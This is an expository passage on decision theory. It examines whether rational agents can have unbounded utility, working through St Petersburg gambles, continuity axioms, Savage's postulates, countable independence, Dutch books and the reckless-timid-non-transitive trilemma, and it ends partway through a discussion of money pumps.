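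In *The topology of fear*, Chichilnisky (2009) reproduces the axiom of monotone continuity from Arrow's book. Suppose option a is better than option b, and take any outcome c and any vanishing sequence of events. If a is changed to give c whenever the nth event happens, and b stays the same, a must still be better than b for all large enough n. The same must hold if b is changed in this way and a stays the same. Arrow, who credited the axiom to the mathematician C. Villegas, argued that an event far along a vanishing sequence is "'small' by any reasonable standards".

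The axiom also has a technical purpose. The statistician Morris DeGroot remarked that a similar assumption separates countably additive probabilities from those that are only finitely additive. Under countable additivity, the probabilities of the events in a vanishing sequence must shrink to zero, but under finite additivity alone they could all stay at 1. For example, the probability that the first head comes after toss n could be 1 for every n.

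The conflict with unbounded utility takes four steps. They use the same premises as before, with monotone continuity in place of the Archimedean axiom.

1. Let X⁺ be the same as X except that a head on the first toss gives utility 3 instead of 2. By dominance, X⁺ is better than X.
2. Replace everything that X⁺ gives after toss n with O. This shortened X⁺ has finitely many outcomes and a utility of n + 1/2.
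3. Xₙ₊₁ has utility n + 1, so it is better than the shortened X⁺. By dominance, X is better than Xₙ₊₁. By transitivity, X is better than the shortened X⁺.
4. Step 3 holds for every n. But X⁺ is better than X, so monotone continuity requires the shortened X⁺ to be better than X once n is large enough. This is a contradiction.

If n is 100, the change affects an event with a probability of only about 8 × 10⁻³¹, but it still turns an option better than X into one worse than X. The same is true of any later cut, because the better first prize adds only 1/2 to the agent's expected utility, while the prizes removed would add more than any finite amount.

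As with Archimedean continuity, the conflict arises only with an option like X. An agent that chooses only between options with finitely many outcomes can have unbounded utility and still satisfy monotone continuity. The outcome c has a fixed utility, so substituting c on less and less likely events changes an option's value by less and less. If utility is bounded, this also holds for options with infinitely many outcomes.

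### Continuity under limits

A stronger kind of continuity conflicts with unbounded utility even if every gamble is finite. Let Lₙ be a gamble that gives an outcome of utility 2n with probability 1/n, and O otherwise. For example, L₁₀ is a one-in-ten chance of utility 20, and L₁₀₀₀ is a one-in-a-thousand chance of utility 2,000. Each gamble has an expected utility of 2, so each is better than G. But as n grows, the chance of getting anything other than O falls to zero, so the gambles converge to O in the standard mathematical sense.

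Continuity under limits requires that if every gamble in a converging sequence is at least as good as B, then so is the gamble they converge to. For this sequence, that implies O is at least as good as G, which is false. The argument uses neither X nor dominance, so excluding X from the options does not block it.

Hosoya (2023), in *A Note on the Continuity of Expected Utility Functions*, proves the general result for an agent with complete and transitive preferences over finite gambles. These preferences satisfy both independence and continuity under limits exactly when the agent ranks gambles by the average of a bounded, continuous utility function. (A continuous utility function gives nearly identical outcomes nearly identical utilities.) To show that utility has a ceiling, Hosoya uses gambles with a 1/2ⁿ chance of an outcome whose utility is more than 2ⁿ. These gambles are all better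 than G, but they converge to O.

The result depends heavily on the definition of convergence. By the usual definition, gambles converge to O if the average of v gets ever closer to v(O) for every bounded and continuous function v on the outcomes. If zₙ is the good outcome in Lₙ, the average of v is

(1 − 1/n) × v(O) + 1/n × v(zₙ).

If v always lies between −M and M, the last term lies between −M/n and M/n, so it shrinks to zero and leaves v(O). If v is unbounded, the last term need not shrink to zero. For the agent's own utility function, it is 1/n × 2n, which equals 2 for every n. So the definition counts Lₙ as close to O because it checks only bounded functions. An agent with unbounded utility can fairly object that this restriction assumes what the argument is meant to prove.

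Hosoya treats the result as an obstacle because it rules out square-root and logarithmic utility, which economists often want to use. To get around it, Hosoya proposes an axiom called sequential continuity. The axiom requires a series of closed sets of outcomes, each inside the interior of the next, that together cover all outcomes, with continuity under limits required only within each set. For an agent with logarithmic utility, the sets could be all sums from 1/10 to 10 units, then from 1/100 to 100, then from 1/1000 to 1,000, and so on. The prizes in L₁, L₂, L₃ and the rest eventually fall outside each set, so the axiom does not apply to the sequence as a whole.

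With this weaker axiom, utility must still be continuous but can be unbounded. Hosoya extends the theorem to gambles with infinitely many outcomes, provided each gamble's outcomes stay within a region where every continuous utility function is bounded. X is not one of these gambles, so the repair does not affect the two earlier proofs.

### How hard the axioms are to reject

Continuity under limits is the easiest of the three axioms to give up. If it applies to all gambles, it implies the other two, so an agent can reject it and keep them. It is also the only one that covers cases where the prize grows as its probability shrinks. In effect, it requires that the larger prize not make up for the vanishing chance, but for an agent with unbounded utility, it can. Someone who values every euro equally finds a one-in-a-million chance of two million euros as good as two euros, and has no reason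 to change their mind when the odds become one in a billion and the prize two billion.

There is still a practical argument for the axiom. Nobody knows probabilities exactly, and an agent that violates the axiom may reverse its choice because of an error far too small to detect in the probability it assigns to a large enough prize. But this shows only that unbounded utility is hard to act on, not that the preferences are irrational.

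The other two axioms hold the stakes fixed. Archimedean continuity varies the chance of a single option A, and monotone continuity puts the same outcome c on less and less likely events. An agent that violates them can't explain its preferences by pointing to a bigger prize, but it can object that Arrow's standard of smallness is too narrow. The tail of X has a tiny probability but contributes infinite expected utility, so the agent has a reason to care about losing it.

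This reply is more convincing for monotone continuity than for the Archimedean axiom. The agent violates monotone continuity when comparing X with a slightly improved version that lacks X's tail. An agent that violates the Archimedean axiom gives up any sure good, including its life, for any chance of X. Defenders of unbounded utility can say that the usual examples, such as crossing a road for a better lunch, involve ordinary outcomes and not gambles like X. But they still need to explain why an agent should never consider a chance of X too small to justify giving up a sure outcome.

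Chichilnisky rejects monotone continuity for a different reason. She argues that it gives too little weight to rare catastrophes. Her example comes from Arrow. Suppose someone can have either nothing or one cent with a small risk of death. Since a cent is better than nothing, monotone continuity requires that the cent be worth taking if the risk is small enough. Arrow admitted that this might at first sound outrageous, and suggested thinking about a billion dollars instead of a cent. Chichilnisky replies that a person could reasonably accept a small enough risk for a billion dollars or a cancer cure, and still refuse any risk for a cent.

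Chichilnisky shows that, when utility is bounded, monotone continuity is equivalent to insensitivity to rare events. An agent is insensitive in this sense if, whenever it prefers one option to another, changing the outcomes of sufficiently unlikely events cannot reverse that preference. Unbounded utility makes an agent sensitive to rare events in one way, because for any chance, however small, there may be an outcome good or bad enough to reverse its preference. But an agent that averages utilities over finitely many outcomes will still disregard a small enough chance of a fixed outcome, such as death in Arrow's example. Chichilnisky wants a fixed catastrophe to matter however unlikely it is, and unbounded utility does not guarantee that.

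The alternative is a rule that adds a second term to expected utility:

W = λ × (expected utility) + (1 − λ) × (a term for extreme events),

where λ is between 0 and 1. In one of Chichilnisky's examples, the states are points on a line, and the second term is the utility that an option approaches as the states get further and further out. An option that brings death in every state beyond some point n has the utility of death as its second term, however large n is. Moving n outwards makes death less likely but does not reduce this penalty. A cent is too small to make up for it, though a billion dollars might be enough.

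The penalty does not depend on how rare the catastrophe is. Death in the states between 1,000 and 1,001 leaves the second term unchanged, so the rule treats it exactly as expected utility would, while death in every state beyond 1,001 brings the full penalty even if it is less likely. Someone who dreads small risks of death has no obvious reason to draw this distinction. Arrow's example is also less shocking with numbers. If a person thinks losing their life is a billion times worse than losing a cent, they maximize expected utility by taking the cent only when the risk of death is below about one in a billion. People who drive to a cheaper shop already accept some risk of death for a small saving.

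If the example counts against monotone continuity, it also counts against Archimedean continuity, since getting a cent is better than getting nothing, and getting nothing is better than dying. That would weaken both arguments for bounded utility, but it would not be an argument for unbounded utility. Chichilnisky assumes bounded utility throughout and gives the St Petersburg paradox as the reason.

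## Why dropping continuity does not end the conflict

An agent could reject both continuity axioms and accept that any chance of X, however small, is better than any sure outcome, but its preferences would still conflict with other widely held axioms. These axioms concern how the value of a gamble depends on the values of its possible outcomes, rather than how to treat small probabilities.

### Savage's seventh postulate

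In 1954 Savage published seven axioms for choosing between options whose outcomes depend on the state of the world. He derived both probabilities and utilities from the agent's preferences. The first six axioms imply that the agent ranks options with finitely many outcomes by expected utility, and the seventh extends the result to all other options. The seventh axiom requires that if one option is at least as good as every outcome of another, it is at least as good as the other option. (The same must hold with "no better than" in place of "at least as good as".) For example, someone who prefers a week by the sea to every prize in a raffle should not prefer a raffle ticket to the week by the sea.

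X breaks this rule. The proof again uses X⁺, which differs from X only in its slightly better first prize.

1. X is better than every sure outcome, by Menger's construction, so it is better than every outcome of X⁺.
2. By the seventh postulate, X is at least as good as X⁺.
3. By dominance, X⁺ is better than X. This contradicts step 2.

This proof uses the same premises as the earlier ones, except that the seventh postulate replaces continuity. It still assumes expected utility for finite gambles. Deriving this premise requires the Archimedean axiom, but only for finite gambles, where the axiom is compatible with unbounded utility.

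An agent that ranks options by finite averages always obeys the seventh postulate, because if a number is at least as high as every number in a list, it is also at least as high as their average. X is an exception because the agent values it above each of its outcomes, so its value can't be any kind of average of theirs.

When Savage wrote his book, he thought that his axioms allowed unbounded utility, and he proved the expected utility formula only for options with bounded utility. Wakker credits Fishburn and Savage with discovering some years later, while working on a theory of more general gambles, that the axioms rule out unbounded utility. Fishburn published the proof in his 1970 textbook and described it as essentially Savage's. Like the argument above, the proof compares a St Petersburg gamble with a version in which one outcome is better. The agent must prefer the improved version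 and also find the two versions equally good.

Savage's axioms apply to every possible assignment of outcomes to states, so X is automatically one of the options. Cassese (2023), in *Subjective Expected Utility and Psychological Gambles*, traces the limit on utility to this assumption, combined with a division of the states into infinitely many events of positive probability. (For X, these events are a first head on toss 1, on toss 2 and so on.) For agents that choose from a smaller set of options, and whose ranking of options fits their ranking of outcomes, Cassese derives the formula

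value of an option = its expected utility + a "bubble".

Utility can be unbounded here, but every available option must have a finite expected utility, which excludes X. The agent may attach an extra value, called the bubble, to the unbounded part of an option. This value is zero for any option whose utilities are bounded, so truncated gambles have no bubble.

### A gamble that is better than itself

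In 2022 the computer scientist Paul Christiano gave a proof that doesn't use numerical utilities. It starts with a baseline O and an endless list of outcomes a₁, a₂, a₃, .... For each outcome on the list, the agent prefers an even chance of the next outcome or O to getting that outcome for certain. It also prefers an even chance of a₁ or O to getting O for certain. If O has utility 0, outcomes with utilities of 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on fit this description, since an even chance of 3 or 0 is worth 1.5, which is more than 1. Every agent with unbounded utility has such a list, because for any outcome there is another so good that an even chance of it or O is better.

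Let Z be the gamble

1/2 O + 1/4 a₁ + 1/8 a₂ + 1/16 a₃ + …,

where the fractions are probabilities. Now replace each of its outcomes with the even gamble that the agent prefers to it.

| Outcome in Z | Probability | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| O | 1/2 | even chance of a₁ or O |
| a₁ | 1/4 | even chance of a₂ or O |
| a₂ | 1/8 | even chance of a₃ or O |
| a₃ | 1/16 | even chance of a₄ or O |

Every replacement is an improvement, so the new gamble should be better than Z. But each outcome has the same probability as it does in Z. a₁ appears only in the first row, so its probability is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Similarly, a₂ has probability 1/8 and a₃ has 1/16. Half of each row's probability goes to O, for a total of 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2. The new gamble is therefore Z, so Z is better than itself.

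The proof adds only probabilities, not utilities, and probabilities sum to one in any order. This rearrangement therefore avoids the nonsense that can come from reordering an infinite series with no finite sum.

The proof assumes that no gamble is better than itself, that the agent has preferences about gambles like Z, and that the agent cares only about outcomes and their final probabilities. Its only other assumption is part of countable independence, which extends independence to mixtures of infinitely many gambles. If every gamble in one list is at least as good as its counterpart in another, and both lists are mixed in the same proportions, countable independence requires the first mixture to be at least as good as the second. If some gamble with positive probability is also better than its counterpart, the first mixture must be better. Christiano's proof needs only the case in which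 every gamble is better than its counterpart.

He does not assume that the agent's preferences are complete or transitive, or that the agent ranks even finite gambles by expected utility. His result therefore still applies to an agent that gave up transitivity to escape Arrow's theorem. The outcomes on the list need not improve steeply, as long as the agent would always accept one small, fixed risk of ending up with O, such as one in ten million, to move to the next outcome.

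### Weaker assumptions

In a follow-up, Christiano showed that a contradiction remains even if we assume only that improving every part of an infinite mixture never makes it worse, not that it always makes it better. His proof also assumes that the agent's preferences are transitive and that a mixture of two gambles ranks strictly between them whenever one is better than the other.

The new gamble, V, gives O with probability 1/3, a₁ with 2/9, a₂ with 4/27, a₃ with 8/81 and so on, so that each outcome is two-thirds as likely as the one before. First replace a₁ with O, which doesn't make the gamble better. O now has probability 5/9. Next, pair the 4/27 chance of a₂ with an equal chance of O, and replace the pair with an 8/27 chance of a₁. This doesn't make the gamble better either, since a₁ is no better than an even chance of a₂ or O. Do the same for a₃, a₄ and the rest. These pairs use up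 4/9 of the probability of O and leave 1/9. The result is

W = 1/9 O + 8/27 a₁ + 16/81 a₂ + …,

and V is at least as good as W. However, V is also the same gamble as a 3/4 chance of W with O otherwise. For example, it gives a₁ with probability 3/4 × 8/27 = 2/9. Since W is better than O, a 3/4 chance of W must be worse than W, so V is worse than W.

An agent can avoid this result by treating all gambles of infinite expected utility as equally good. A 3/4 chance of W, with O otherwise, is then as good as W, but so is a one-in-a-million chance. This violates dominance, because a chance of W never turns out better than W itself and sometimes turns out worse.

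If utility is unbounded below as well as above, the contradiction needs even less. Suppose a gamble has outcomes with utilities

1, −2, 7, −14, 31, −62, …

and probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. Group the first two outcomes together, then the next two, and continue in the same way. In the first group, 1 is twice as likely as −2, so the average is 0. In the second group, 7 is twice as likely as −14, and the average is again 0. Every group is as good as O, so the whole gamble should be no better than O.

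We can now leave the first outcome on its own and pair the second with the third, the fourth with the fifth, and so on. The first outcome has utility 1. In the first pair, −2 is twice as likely as 7, so the average is (−4 + 7)/3 = 1. Every later pair also has an average of 1. The whole gamble should therefore be at least as good as G, the sure outcome with utility 1. By transitivity, O is at least as good as G, which is false.

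This argument requires only that if every gamble in a mixture is at least as good as a given sure outcome, the mixture is too, and that if every gamble is no better than that outcome, the mixture is no better either. This assumption is much weaker than countable independence. The argument applies to anyone who thinks that each extra life saved is as good as the last and each extra life lost is as bad as the last.

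### Two St Petersburg tickets

These proofs depend on a rule for how an agent should compare infinite mixtures, and someone might doubt that rationality requires any such rule. Russell and Isaacs try to show what goes wrong in practice for an agent that breaks the rule. Their example is Lin, the woman who values every extra dollar equally. She owns ticket A for a St Petersburg game with prizes of $2, $4, $8 and so on. A stranger in Long Beach has ticket B for an identical game with a different coin. He offers her $100 to swap tickets, and the round trip would cost her $50.

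| Lin's strategy | What she ends up with |
|---|---|
| Stay at home | A |
| Go, then keep her ticket | A − $50 |
| Go, then trade | B + $50 |

The two tickets offer the same prizes with the same probabilities, so B + $50 is better than A, and Lin sets off. (If she preferred A by $50 or more, the same argument would apply with the tickets exchanged.) On the doorstep she learns that someone has tossed the coin for B. The first head came on toss 4, so the ticket is worth $16, and trading would bring her $116. But A is still better than any sure sum, so she keeps it and goes home, even though it has only a 1 in 64 chance of paying more than $116.

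Lin would have done the same whatever she had learned, since every possible result of B is a finite sum. She was therefore certain to end up with A − $50, which in every possible state is $50 worse than staying at home. The stranger can make the loss as large as they like. If the fare were a million dollars and the bonus two million, she would set off for the same reason and end up with a million dollars less than if she had stayed at home.

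A more careful Lin would foresee that she won't trade, and would stay at home. In Russell and Isaacs's second story, the stranger is on his way to her house, and she can pay $50 to stop him. If he comes, he will tell her what ticket A has won and then offer to exchange it for B if she pays him $100. Lin knows that once she hears a definite sum for A, she will prefer B − $100. So meeting him means ending up with B − $100, which she now considers worse than A − $50. She pays the $50 to avoid learning what A has won, even though she could have heard it for free, refused the trade and kept A.

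Lin could instead choose the best plan at the start and follow it even when she no longer likes it. Russell and Isaacs object that this is giving up, since decision theory would then guide her only once, when she chooses the plan.

### The Countable Sure Thing Principle

Lin's current preference differs from the one she will have no matter what she learns. Savage's Sure Thing Principle forbids this when there are finitely many things she might learn. For example, someone who would take the train whether or not it rained should take it without checking the forecast.

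Russell and Isaacs extend the principle to any finite or infinite list of events, provided that each event has a positive probability and exactly one will happen. Under this Countable Sure Thing Principle, if B is at least as good as A given each event, then B is at least as good as A overall. If B is also better given one of the events, it is better overall.

Lin can't satisfy this. If the first head for A comes on toss n, A is worth exactly 2ⁿ dollars, and B is better than that. This is true for every n, so B must be better than A. The same reasoning about the first head for B implies that A must be better than B.

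When the agent cares only about outcomes and their probabilities, the principle amounts to countable independence. Ranking X above each of its outcomes violates this axiom. X is a mixture of its outcomes in the proportions 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and it is also a mixture of copies of itself in the same proportions. Since X is better than each of its outcomes, the axiom implies that the mixture of copies is better than the mixture of outcomes. Both mixtures are X, so X would be better than itself.

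The same method yields Savage's seventh postulate for any gamble with countably many outcomes. If gamble A is at least as good as every outcome of gamble B, we can treat A as a mixture of copies of itself, weighted by the probabilities of B's outcomes. Countable independence then makes A at least as good as B. Comparing two options state by state yields dominance in the same way. All the arguments in this section therefore rely on countable independence or some part of it.

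Without Archimedean continuity, countable independence permits some things to be infinitely better than others. Russell and Isaacs describe Maggie, who ranks gambles by their chance of a trip to the aquarium and considers the chance of a trip to the park only to break ties. Her preferences satisfy countable independence, although no ordinary utility function can represent them. They are not unbounded in the sense defined earlier, because nothing is so good that a 50% chance of it is better than a sure trip to the aquarium.

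Russell proved in 2020 that an agent with complete and transitive preferences satisfies countable independence exactly when it can measure each outcome by a sequence of numbers between −1 and 1, in order of importance, and compare gambles lexicographically by the average of each number in turn. There can be infinitely many levels of decreasing importance, as when someone puts today's happiness before tomorrow's, tomorrow's before the next day's, and so on. But there must be a most important level, and utility is bounded on every level. If ordinary independence also holds, countable independence is equivalent to there being no infinite sequence of gambles in which each is at least twice as good as the one before, relative to some baseline. An agent that gives up continuity and keeps countable independence can therefore have infinite values, but not unbounded utility.

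### From finitely many results to infinitely many

This problem does not arise if the games have a maximum number of tosses. If both games stopped after 1,000 tosses, each ticket would be worth $1,000 to Lin. She would keep A if B's first head came within nine tosses, since trading would then bring at most $612, and would trade if it came later, which has a probability of 1/512. Those rare trades would make the trip worth about $939 to her after the fare. With a limit of a million tosses, she would trade only about once in half a million trips, but the trip would be worth nearly a million dollars. With no limit, she never trades and always loses the $50 fare. Someone could conclude from this that intuitions about finite cases are a poor guide to infinite ones, and accept the Sure Thing Principle only for finite lists.

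Russell and Isaacs reply that the best reasons for the finite principle apply equally to the countable one. One such reason is that new information should not lead an agent into a strategy that is worse in every state than another it could have followed. This applies even when the information answers a question with infinitely many possible answers. For example, nobody about to look out of a window has a finite list of everything they might see.

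Another reason concerns the value of free information. The statistician I. J. Good proved that, under ideal conditions, an agent that maximizes expected utility never prefers to decide without it. Agents that violate the finite Sure Thing Principle sometimes do, and critics count this against them. Lin has the same fault, since she would rather commit to the trade before hearing what B has won.

### McGee's bets and Satan's apple

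*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) had already argued that sure losses do not show irrationality when infinities are involved. One of its examples is a Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent finds individually attractive but that together guarantee a loss. The philosopher Vann McGee published this one in 1999, and its bets depend on when a coin first lands tails.

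| Bet | The agent loses | The agent wins | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 if tails never comes | $3 if it comes on toss 1 | $1.50 |
| 2 | $4 if it comes on toss 1 | $9 if it comes on toss 2 | $0.25 |
| 3 | $10 if it comes on toss 2 | $21 if it comes on toss 3 | $0.125 |
| 4 | $22 if it comes on toss 3 | $45 if it comes on toss 4 | $0.0625 |

The list of bets is infinite. Each loss is $2 more than double the last, and each win is $3 more than double the last. Every bet has a positive expected gain, and these expected gains add up to $2. But an agent that accepts all the bets is certain to lose $1. For example, if tails first comes on toss 3, the agent wins $21 on bet 3 and loses $22 on bet 4.

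In every bet after the first, winning is half as likely as losing, so the win must be worth more than twice the loss. An agent with bounded utility would eventually refuse a bet, because the prizes could not keep growing in value. The Dutch book therefore looks like an argument for bounded utility.

Arntzenius and colleagues reply that liking each bet does not commit an agent to taking all of them, and that the agent should choose between complete sets of bets. The first n bets together have an expected gain of 2 − 1/2ⁿ dollars, so taking more is always better as long as the number is finite, but taking all of them is worse than taking none. No set is best, but the agent can easily choose a good one.

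To show that this is not specific to gambling, they imagine that Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve. She may keep whatever she takes, but if she takes infinitely many pieces, God will expel her from the Garden. Whichever other pieces she takes, she is better off also taking piece 1. If she takes finitely many others, one more does no harm, and if she takes infinitely many, God will expel her anyway, so she may as well have the extra apple. The same is true of every other piece, yet taking them all is a disaster. They conclude that "in infinite cases, rationality does not require one to choose one's dominant options".

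This is a good answer to McGee's Dutch book. Eve's problem involves a single apple and no randomness, so it arises even if her utility is bounded. If an infinite series of attractive offers can ruin even an agent with bounded utility, McGee's Dutch book is weak evidence against unbounded utility.

Whatever Eve chooses, she could have chosen something better, so she can hardly be blamed for failing to choose the best. Russell and Isaacs point out that this defense doesn't help Lin. She has only three strategies, and neither of the other two is sure to do at least as well as staying at home. Russell and Isaacs argue only against choosing a dominated strategy when some strategy that dominates it is undominated.

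### Whether a sequence of choices can be irrational

Arntzenius and colleagues have a different answer for agents that make only a few choices, one after another. They describe two tickets whose payouts are powers of two, with one paying exactly twice as much as the other. If one ticket pays $1, the other pays $2. If it pays any larger amount, the other pays double with probability 3/7 and half with probability 4/7, so the other's expected payout is 3/7 × 2 + 4/7 × 1/2 = 8/7 of the known amount. This is true whichever ticket's payout the player knows.

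In the first round, the officials tell the player what ticket A pays and offer, for one cent, to add B's value minus A's to the player's bank account. They then make the player forget A's value, announce what ticket B pays, and offer the opposite exchange for another cent. A player who hears that A pays $4 expects to gain about 56 cents by paying, and paying again looks just as attractive whatever B pays. But the two exchanges cancel out, so the player has lost two cents.

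Arntzenius and colleagues find no mistake in either decision. At each round the player chooses the option with the higher expected value and can't change past choices. The player is unfortunate in being unable to make a binding commitment not to pay. Arntzenius and colleagues compare the player to two friends in separate rooms who have agreed to share their winnings. One hears the value of A and the other the value of B, and each has a good reason to pay, although together they are sure to lose. On this view, which some philosophers call time-slice rationality, rationality governs what an agent does at each moment, and a sequence of rational choices can't itself be irrational.

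Russell and Isaacs answer that the same issue arises without infinity. Agents that violate the finite Sure Thing Principle also reach a sure loss through choices that each look right at the time. If the time-slice view excuses Lin, it excuses them too, and removes one of the main arguments for ordinary expected utility theory. They add that the objection to Lin can concern what she endorses at a single time. At home she endorses trading A for B + $50, although for every possible result of B she endorses keeping A.

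Frank Arntzenius, one of the three authors, later gave an argument that supports this reply. In 2008 he considered a person whose friend has the same values and initial beliefs, has learned something new, and can only give advice. Surely the person should follow that advice. A friend of Lin's who had seen the result of B would advise her to keep A, whatever the result was. Lin therefore knows in advance what a better-informed friend would advise, and still prefers to trade.

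Arntzenius and colleagues admit that their position has strange results, which they accept as a consequence of allowing unbounded utility. In the two-ticket game, a person who learns the value of their own ticket wants to switch, but would want to keep it if they learned the value of the other ticket instead. Someone who could choose which value to hear could therefore decide in advance whether to want to switch.

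The comparison with finite cases is a strong argument against anyone who accepts the finite Sure Thing Principle because its violators choose dominated strategies or avoid free information. It has no force against the philosopher Lara Buchak and others who reject the finite principle, and Russell and Isaacs say that such people are not their target. Someone who accepts the finite principle on other grounds can also resist the argument. Russell and Isaacs acknowledge that two familiar arguments for the finite principle extend less easily to infinite cases: one appeals to how an agent would fare over a long run of similar choices, and the other to sets of bets that the agent accepts all at once. The apple example helps explain why the argument from bets is harder to extend, since an agent that finds each of infinitely many offers attractive need not accept them all together.

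A defender of unbounded utility might also restrict the Countable Sure Thing Principle so that it doesn't apply to gambles that are better than all of their own outcomes. The principle would still apply to many gambles with infinitely many outcomes, including all those with a finite expected utility. But the exempted gambles are exactly the ones for which Lin violates the principle, and she would still pay the fare to Long Beach.

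## Giving up transitivity, or ignoring tiny probabilities

The arguments so far all involve a gamble with infinitely many possible outcomes or an infinite sequence of gambles, so someone could dismiss them by refusing to reason about infinity. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) presents a problem that remains even then. Each of its gambles has at most two outcomes, and it doesn't assume that the agent maximizes expected utility.

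### The devil's offers

A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, and immediate death otherwise. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and each further trade again multiplies the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999.

| Trades made | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
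|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | certain |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 |
| 693 | 10^693 | about 1 in 2 |
| 2,302 | 10^2,302 | just under 1 in 10 |
| 6,904 | 10^6,904 | just over 1 in 1,000 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each trade looks good, since ten times as much life seems well worth an extra 0.1% risk. But a person who makes all 50,000 trades gives up a guaranteed year of life for almost certain death. Some people may doubt that such long lives are worth having, so Francis, in *Summary*, a short account of the paper, describes a version in which each trade multiplies the number of lives saved by ten. Refusing a trade is harder to defend in that version.

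### Reckless, timid or non-transitive

Beckstead and Thomas show that any way of ranking such gambles has at least one of three properties. They define these properties for gambles that give the agent either a finite payoff or the baseline outcome.

- Reckless: for any payoff x, however good, and any probability p above zero, however small, there is a payoff y such that a chance p of y is better than x for certain.
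- Timid: however strictly one defines a "slight" decrease in probability, there are a payoff x and probabilities p and q, with q only slightly lower than p, such that no payoff y makes a chance q of y better than a chance p of x.
- Non-transitive: the ranking of some gambles violates transitivity.

The proof supposes that an agent is neither timid nor non-transitive.

1. Because the agent is not timid, there is some standard of slightness by which a large enough payoff always makes up for a slight decrease in probability.
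2. Start with any payoff x for certain. Lower the probability slightly and raise the payoff enough to make the new gamble better.
3. Repeat this until the probability has fallen to any chosen p.
4. By transitivity, the last gamble is better than x for certain. Since x and p could be anything, the agent is reckless.

If a drop of 0.1% counts as slight, 27,618 steps take the probability from certainty to below one in a trillion. If the standard for "slight" is stricter at some probabilities than at others, the steps could keep shrinking and never pass some value p₀. Beckstead and Thomas rule this out by requiring that every number near enough to p₀ count as close to it. Once the probability is that near, one step reaches p₀ and another goes below it.

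Recklessness generalizes unbounded utility to agents that don't maximize expected utility. An agent that does maximize expected utility is timid exactly when its utility has a ceiling. Suppose the ceiling is M, the lowest number that no outcome's utility exceeds. For any p and any slightly lower q, some outcome x has a utility so close to M that p × u(x) is at least q × M. A chance q of any outcome is then no better than a chance p of x. If there is no ceiling, then for any x some outcome y has a utility above p × u(x)/q. A chance q of y is then better than a chance p of x, so the agent isn't timid.

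For example, suppose an agent's utility for w years is w/(w + 1000), which never reaches 1. It stops after six trades with the devil, with a 99.4% chance of a million years. A million years has a utility of 1/1.001, slightly more than 0.999, so no number of years could make up for another 0.1% drop in probability. An agent with utility log(1 + w) stops after about a thousand trades, with a 37% chance of 10^1,000 years. But this agent is still reckless, because the devil could keep it trading by making the payoffs grow faster.

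A different theory of risk doesn't necessarily help. In Lara Buchak's theory, a chance p of y is worth r(p) × u(y), where the function r can give small probabilities less weight. If r(p) is p², a one-in-a-million chance gets a weight of only one in a trillion. But if utility is unbounded, some payoff is still large enough to make up for that.

Menger's problem also arises for every reckless agent that accepts dominance and transitivity. Beckstead and Thomas start with any payoff x₀ and choose x₁ so that a 1/2 chance of it is better than x₀ for certain, x₂ so that a 1/4 chance of it is better than x₁ for certain, and so on. A gamble that gives each xₙ with probability 1/2ⁿ is at least as good as a 1/2ⁿ chance of xₙ alone, which is better than xₙ₋₁ for certain. Since this holds for every n, the gamble is better than each of its own outcomes.

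The trilemma shows that an agent must be reckless or timid unless it gives up transitivity, which some philosophers think is open to doubt. Unlike Arrow's theorem, it doesn't show that reckless preferences are inconsistent.

### The case against transitivity

Temkin (2014), in *Rethinking the Good*, describes two questions he has put to thousands of people. He first asks whether it would be better to suffer a certain pain or a slightly milder one that lasts two, three or five times as long. He then asks them to compare two very long lives, one with fifteen mosquito bites a month and two years of excruciating torture that the person later forgets, and the other with sixteen bites a month and no torture. He estimates that more than 95% of people prefer the shorter pain in the first case, and that more than 95% prefer the life with the extra bites in the second, however long the lives are.

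If "better than" is transitive, these answers conflict. A series of lives can start with the torture, with the pain becoming slightly milder and lasting several times longer at each step. According to the first answer, every step makes the life worse. After enough steps the pain is no worse than one extra mosquito bite a month, so by transitivity the life with torture is better than the life with extra bites.

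Temkin suggests that people apply different standards to different comparisons. They compare similar pains by roughly multiplying intensity by duration. When they compare torture with mosquito bites, they consider how badly each pain would affect the person's life, and by that standard no number of bites is as bad as torture. On what Temkin calls the Essentially Comparative View, both standards can be correct, because the factors that matter in judging an outcome depend on the alternative it is compared with. This view doesn't guarantee transitivity. The rival Internal Aspects View does, because it holds that each outcome has a fixed degree of goodness that depends only on its own features.

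Kraut, in a review also titled *Rethinking the Good*, gives a less contrived example. In a league of three baseball teams, A always beats B because of its pitching, B always beats C because of its batting, and C always beats A because of its strategy. It is reasonable to call A better than B, B better than C and C better than A, because a different skill decides each match.

The devil's offers fit this pattern. Neighbouring tickets carry nearly the same risk, so the person chooses between them by the number of years. But the sure year and the last ticket differ so much in the chance of surviving the night that the extra years no longer seem to matter.

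Temkin once concluded that "better than" is not transitive. He now says that this was too strong, and that his arguments show only that one of several attractive premises must be false. He compares himself to a juggler who can't bear to drop any ball. Rejecting transitivity would undermine ordinary ways of choosing. Someone deciding between seven cars might compare two at a time and discard the loser. Without transitivity, a car discarded early could be better than the eventual winner.

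Critics prefer to reject one of the other premises. *Spectrum arguments and hypersensitivity* (2017) argues that there are strong independent reasons to reject the combinations of judgments that conflict with transitivity. Thomas (2021), in *Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?*, thinks at least some spectrum arguments arise from vagueness, even though they differ in form from the puzzle about how many hairs a man can lose before he is bald. For the devil's offers, this could mean that the person should stop somewhere, although nothing settles exactly where. Kraut doubts that the comparison with baldness refutes Temkin. We can easily deny that one hair can never make a difference, but we need a separate reason to deny that a much longer pain is worse than a slightly more intense one.

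### Exploiting an agent with cyclic preferences

The usual objection to non-transitive preferences is that someone could use them to take the agent's money. Suppose an agent prefers each of the devil's tickets to the one before, but would exchange the sure year only for a ticket with at least a 10% chance. It then prefers ticket 2,301 to the sure year and ticket 2,302 to ticket 2,301, but it prefers the sure year to ticket 2,302.

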